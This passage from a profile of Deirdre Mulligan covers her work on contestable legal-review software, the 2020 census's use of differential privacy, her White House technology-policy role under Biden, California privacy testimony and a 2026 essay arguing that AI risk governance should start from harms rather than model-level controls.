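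In a lawsuit over faulty brakes, a car maker's engineers might have called the fault "the squeal" and rarely written the word "brake", so the software would rank their emails as irrelevant. If an explanation listed the words that lowered an email's score, a lawyer would see the mistake at once, but only if she opened that email. In their interviews, Mulligan and Kluttz found that lawyers concentrated on checking the documents the software had marked as relevant and paid less attention to the rejected ones. Other researchers had found the same habit among radiologists, who caught many of their software's false alarms but hardly looked again at scans it had passed as normal.

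A contestable system would be designed to break this habit. It could show the lawyer some of the rejected emails, especially those classified with the least confidence. She would have to set the cut-off between relevant and irrelevant herself, knowing its consequences, instead of accepting a default. When she marked a "squeal" email as relevant, the software would learn from the correction and move similar emails up the list. It might occasionally hand part of the sorting back to her, since experiments in other fields suggest that this keeps people alert.

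This contrast reflects the software of the late 2010s, when an explanation was usually a fixed list of factors. A language model can now answer follow-up questions about a document. But a fluent answer may not describe how the software ranked that document, and it does not correct the ranking of the other emails.

The main objection is that a chance to contest helps little if people lack the time, expertise or power to use it. Lawyers should be well placed to do so, because they have training, a duty to the court and some authority over the tools. Yet *Who needs imagination?*, which draws on 20 interviews with legal professionals and 15 hours of training videos, describes a lack of curiosity about how these systems work. Checking rejected emails also costs money, and the car maker's lawyers may not want to find the most damaging one. The other side in the lawsuit has the most to gain from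 checking but has no access to the system.

Mulligan best answers the part about expertise. The design is supposed to teach professionals how the system behaves. For the public, Mulligan and Bamberger proposed expert committees and simulations that would let people try out different versions of fairness. She says less about time, beyond proposing to make the important choices hard to skip. On power, the chapter treats laws and professional duties as still necessary, and it focuses more on the system's users than on the people it is used to judge. A government employee able to question the fraud model would have helped the grocers somewhat, but only if she had wanted to question it. Kluttz and colleagues called contestable design "a research agenda, not a suite of settled techniques".

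### Noise in the census

Mulligan studied openness on a national scale by looking at the US Census Bureau. The law requires the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, but outsiders can sometimes work out individual answers by combining published tables. For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. In its basic form, the method ensures that for any two datasets that differ by one person's record, the probability of publishing any particular result differs by at most a factor of e^ε. The publisher chooses ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy but less accurate figures.

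That accuracy matters because census data help determine how seats in Congress are divided, where electoral districts are drawn and how public money is distributed, as *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) explains. The Bureau had protected earlier censuses partly by swapping data between records, and kept the details secret. This time it released the program from its 2018 trial, including 62,572 lines of Python code. In October 2019 it also reissued 2010 census data that it had run through a prototype, according to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020).

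In *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024), Mulligan and her co-authors examined what this openness had achieved. They used the handoff model, which she had developed with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Analysts use it to study what else changes when a job passes from one person or technology to another, in this case the job of protecting census answers. Even if the new method does the same job, it may give power to different people or prioritize different values.

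One shift was in who counted as an expert. Theoretical computer scientists joined social scientists and political advocates in the working groups of two census oversight committees, and some helped put differential privacy into practice. People outside the Bureau could examine the code, but they had no say in the decision to use the method. According to Abdu and colleagues, the Bureau thought its legal duty of confidentiality left that decision to the Bureau.

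Some important choices were still open, such as which figures the Bureau should publish without noise and how it might serve values like equity. Abdu and colleagues found that these choices were often less visible than the technical details, and so harder for people to influence. They also warned about "objects without experts", a warning that fits the reaction to the code. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, the Bureau's efforts at transparency looked like the opposite to data users who could not follow the code.

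The paper recommends making values and policy at least as visible as the technical details. In the census case, that would have meant asking early how much accuracy a small town should give up to protect its residents, and who should decide. People can have a view on that without being able to read Python code, but they would need someone they trust to tell them how a given amount of noise affects their town's figures.

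## What did she do in the White House, and what has she done since?

Mulligan had written for years about how government agencies choose and misuse software. In February 2023 she took leave from Berkeley when the Biden administration made her deputy US chief technology officer for policy, a post in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) that gave her a part in those choices. Her predecessor, Lynne Parker, had left in August 2022, according to Perez.

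Mulligan's job was to ensure that federal policy drew on expertise in technology and data. She was also principal adviser to the National AI Initiative Office, which coordinates AI research and policy among agencies, industry and universities, according to FedScoop's *Deirdre Mulligan appointed White House deputy chief technology officer for policy*. She told CITRIS, a University of California research centre, that in much of her work she had looked for regulation that leads organisations to protect privacy "through policy and technical design". She made a similar argument in her book on privacy officers.

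Mulligan took over as principal deputy U.S. chief technology officer in June 2023, when Alexander Macgillivray stepped down, according to FedScoop's *U.S. Principal Deputy CTO Alexander Macgillivray departs*. By August, Axios reported, three deputies worked under her: Denice Ross, Wade Shen and Austin Bonner, who had taken Mulligan's old policy post.

President Biden never filled the post of chief technology officer, so Mulligan, as principal deputy, led the technology team. Her post did not require Senate confirmation, as the chief's does. Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, was the only official between her and the president's senior staff. The vacancy gave Mulligan more responsibility than her title suggests but no extra legal power, because OSTP advises the president and coordinates policy while other parts of government write the binding rules.

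Her later biographies, including the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Deirdre K. Mulligan*, also call her director of the National AI Initiative Office, without giving dates. She probably became director after March 2024, because the biography that ACM printed that month mentions only the principal deputy post, and FedScoop described her in June 2023 only as an adviser to the office.

Accounts also differ on when she left. Some give 2024 and others January 2025, when the administration ended. The January date seems to mark the end of the whole period when first Macgillivray and then Mulligan served without a chief above them, not her own departure. That makes 2024 more likely, but the month is uncertain. She was certainly in office in March 2024 and out of it by May 2025.

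### The order and the agency rules

The largest AI policy of her time in office was the executive order that Biden signed in October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the government. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can revoke it.

Much of the order assigned tasks to federal agencies. Mulligan (2024) described several in *Keynote With The White House's Deirdre Mulligan* at State of the Net, an internet policy conference in Washington. The Department of Health and Human Services had to plan for the responsible use of AI in health care and look for bias in the algorithms that help deliver it. The Justice Department had to review AI across the criminal justice system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, had to ask the public how to improve privacy impact assessments, in which agencies examine what a new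 system will do with personal data.

OMB also wrote rules for the government's own use of AI, publishing a draft in November 2023 and the final version in March 2024. The strictest requirements covered AI that affects people's rights or safety, such as facial recognition or software that helps distribute benefits. Under the draft that Mulligan described, an agency would have to assess the likely impact of such a system, consult the people it affected, test it in real conditions as well as in the laboratory, and get an independent evaluation. The agency would then have to keep monitoring the system in case its performance drifted.

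If customers had been consulted, the grocers who lost the right to accept food stamps in 2002 might have kept it. But the final rules let each agency decide how to consult people and left it to test its own systems. They recommended only that the testers and developers be different employees, a fairly weak form of independence.

Agencies needed people who could do this work. The White House started a hiring drive called the AI Talent Surge, and the government's personnel office made it easier to hire data scientists and other specialists quickly. Mulligan wanted these specialists involved while an agency was still deciding whether and how to use a technology, not only when it was installing one. The administration eventually recruited more than 250 people with skills in AI or related fields.

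The work on facial recognition began before Mulligan joined. In May 2022, Biden signed an order on policing that called for best practices on facial recognition and predictive algorithms. The National Academies of Sciences then studied facial recognition and found serious concerns about equity, privacy and civil liberties. Mulligan said in the keynote that she and her team were working with the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security on guidelines intended for federal officers, state, tribal and local police, and the companies that sell the technology.

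That is her most direct claim in the speech to a particular piece of work. When she discussed the 2023 order, she spoke of what the president and the administration had done. OMB was responsible for the agency rules, and its director, Shalanda Young, issued the final version. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued the guidance on AI in hiring that Mulligan also praised. Data & Society, a research institute that she advises, credits her team with bringing technical expertise into federal policy, but that is too general to connect her with any one provision. She led the team and defended the policies in public. Nothing shows that she drafted the order or the rules, though she may well have influenced both.

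### Early action and its critics

In the keynote, Mulligan drew a lesson from the 1990s, when policymakers struggled to catch up with the internet as it grew. This time she wanted them to think about design, use and regulation at the technology's "inception". That advice fits chatbots better than the AI that seemed to worry her most. Her examples of harm were from algorithms that denied Black Americans life-saving health care and software that unjustly rejected women's job applications, both of which organisations were already using.

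She also told the audience that "we can't just regulate our way through this world" and that policymakers should treat the design of technology as a tool in its own right. In an interview with ACM the following month, she said her team's core mission was to bring technologists and data scientists into the highest levels of policymaking. She thought they were valuable partly because they could recognise when technology could not solve a problem.

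The interview also shows that her view of privacy had changed. In 2000 she wanted a statute requiring companies to get consent before reusing people's information. By 2024 she thought individual control over data could not fully address the new risks. A company may infer something sensitive about a woman from what her friends have shared, and she cannot prevent this by controlling her own data.

Mulligan praised the administration's record without reservation. At State of the Net, she said it was "hitting it out of the park", and she offered this as the opinion of someone with about thirty years in the field, not just as an official. But she was judging her own employer, and most of her evidence was work the government had started, such as plans, drafts and enforcement priorities. The agency rules were not yet final, so nobody could know whether they protected anyone.

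Wong (2025) reported in *Experts discuss AI implications following Trump administration executive order* that President Trump revoked the 2023 order on taking office in January 2025. That month he also signed another order against existing AI policies that he described as "barriers to American AI innovation". Ramesh Srinivasan of UCLA, one of the academics Wong interviewed, objected to treating AI mainly as a contest between nations.

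The 2023 order placed most of its demands on the government itself. It mainly required AI companies to report on the most powerful models. Mulligan had also presented innovation and competition as goals of the order, and the administration set up a pilot programme to give researchers outside industry access to AI resources. The order may still have burdened companies, but "barriers" is a strong word for reporting requirements.

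The rules for agencies fared better than the order. In April 2025, Trump's OMB replaced them with a memo that kept much of their approach, including extra precautions for the riskiest uses. Mulligan and two co-authors later wrote that the new administration had left the requirements "intact". That slightly overstates the continuity, because the new memo merged the rights-impacting and safety-impacting categories of AI into a single "high-impact" one. Still, the administration wanted agencies to use more AI and evidently found such precautions compatible with that aim. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* reports that three administrations in a row made adoption a priority.

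### California and the chatbot diary

Mulligan returned to her professorship at the School of Information and is still a faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology. She helps organise the group on algorithmic fairness and opacity, and advises the AI Policy Hub at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity.

She soon began working with California's state government. On 21 May 2025 she joined Vera Zakem, the state's chief technology innovation officer, for a "Fireside Chat on AI" with state employees, according to the California Department of Technology. That December Governor Gavin Newsom started the California Innovation Council to advise on technology policy and put Mulligan in its working group on government services. *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) lists seven outside members of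 the group. Six of them, including Mulligan, work at institutions that became formal partners of the state on the same day, to help design, build and evaluate digital services. Such advisers should know what is practical, but their institutions may end up evaluating products they helped make, which could make the evaluations less independent.

Her own public comments in early 2026 were mostly about privacy. When Pohl collected predictions for the year from Berkeley researchers, Mulligan focused on the records that chatbots keep. She said people ask chatbots for emotional support, legal advice and spiritual guidance, and so hand over their "follies, fantasies and fears". She gave three examples of where the records can go. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide, was using his ChatGPT logs in a lawsuit. A court had ordered OpenAI to save all chats for a copyright case. The Department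 of Homeland Security had successfully demanded one user's prompts. She expected more such demands, along with lawsuits over how AI companies collect and use personal data.

This is very close to the diary on a remote server that she described to Congress in 1998. The main difference is that people write more in a conversation than in a diary.

She made the broader argument to a committee of the California Assembly on 3 March. *Testimony of UC Berkeley Professor Deirdre Mulligan Before the California Assembly Committee* (Mulligan, 2026) begins with an often-told story about the retailer Target. Its data scientists had built a model to infer pregnancy from purchases such as unscented lotion and vitamins, and a father learned that his teenage daughter was pregnant after Target sent her maternity coupons. Mulligan said that companies now have far more data and far better ways to draw inferences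 from it.

American privacy laws mostly rely on notice and consent. A company explains what it will collect, and the customer agrees or goes elsewhere. Mulligan argued that this depends on three assumptions that no longer hold:

- People know when a company is collecting their data and have some say over it. But cameras and sensors in shops, streets and workplaces collect data from anyone who happens to be there, and so do other people's devices.
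- People understand what their data reveal. But nobody buying lotion expects to disclose a pregnancy.
- One person's data affect only that person. But companies also use the data to classify, predict and influence others.

She therefore wanted legislators to deal with collective harms, including prices that companies set for each customer based on what they know about that person. She asked for better-staffed regulators with their own engineers, economists and social scientists, because new rules would achieve little without them. She also worried about government agencies buying or subpoenaing personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. She spoke of "surveillance capitalism" and of governments "acting lawlessly", much sharper language than she had used at the consensus-minded Center for Democracy and Technology.

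CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) records her call at the hearing for "real limits" on what companies collect, how data move between contexts and which uses are allowed, a demand that is not in her written statement. It follows naturally from her case against consent, but she did not say where the limits should be. Shops use purchase records to restock their shelves as well as to guess who is pregnant, so legislators would have to decide which inferences to forbid, a decision that consent leaves to the customer.

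### Levees and models

Two weeks later Mulligan published her main work on AI policy since leaving government, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*. In it, Mulligan, Marda and Wang (2026) argue that efforts to manage AI's risks focus too much on the models. Developers and government institutes test what a model can do, train it to refuse certain requests and restrict access to its weights, the numbers that make it work. Mulligan, Marda and Wang consider these measures necessary but think they often do little about the damage AI does in use.

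They distinguish a harm, which has happened to someone, from a hazard, which makes a future harm more likely. They use Hurricane Katrina as a comparison. After a levee broke in New Orleans, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But run-down public services and other infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a stronger levee doesn't fix those. Similarly, a company can improve a model's score on a safety test without making anyone safer. They want policymakers to start with the harm and work backwards through everything that contributes to it, including training, organisations and laws.

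Their more recent example is chatbots. Developers train models not to produce certain kinds of content, but this training can become less effective in long conversations, the kind some distressed people have with chatbots. A developer can forbid such use in its terms of service. The authors point out that carmakers, by contrast, must design for "ordinary abuse" of their cars even if the contract prohibits it.

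The essay examines in detail the case of sexual images that people make or share without the subject's consent. The authors accept that an AI developer should filter its model's outputs, since it can. But the companies that assemble training data can better remove real images of abuse, and each removal then protects every model trained on those data. Charities that work with victims know which images to look for. Payment companies can refuse to serve websites that profit from the images, search engines can stop listing them, and a 2025 federal law requires platforms to take them down when a victim reports them.

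To decide who should do what, the essay uses four criteria from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal: independence, representativeness, expertise and the practical capacity to do the job. AI companies have the capacity and much of the technical expertise, but they are not independent of their own profits and do not represent the people their products affect. The essay therefore recommends that governments require or encourage companies to bring in outside experts, and that public money help pay for the testing. Without these measures, according to the essay, risk management often becomes self-regulation, which Mulligan had found inadequate for online privacy in 2000.

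In the essay, they also distinguish between Biden policies that Mulligan had praised together in 2024. They treat the agency rules as a model because those rules require an agency to examine a particular use of AI along with the staff and setting involved. They cite the 2023 order's reporting requirements for powerful models as an example of too narrow a focus, a mild criticism that she did not make in the keynote.

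Supporters of controls on models have a good answer, which the essay reports but does not try to refute. A developer can make one change before release that affects everything people later do with the model, whereas nobody can supervise millions of separate uses. Image abuse also suits the essay's argument because so many companies stand between the model and the victim. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer network may not have to go through any intermediary. For biological weapons there is at least one, since companies that sell made-to-order DNA can screen their orders, and OSTP published a framework for this in 2024. Working backwards from the harm could still lead policymakers to control the model in hacking cases, but the essay does not test the method on one.
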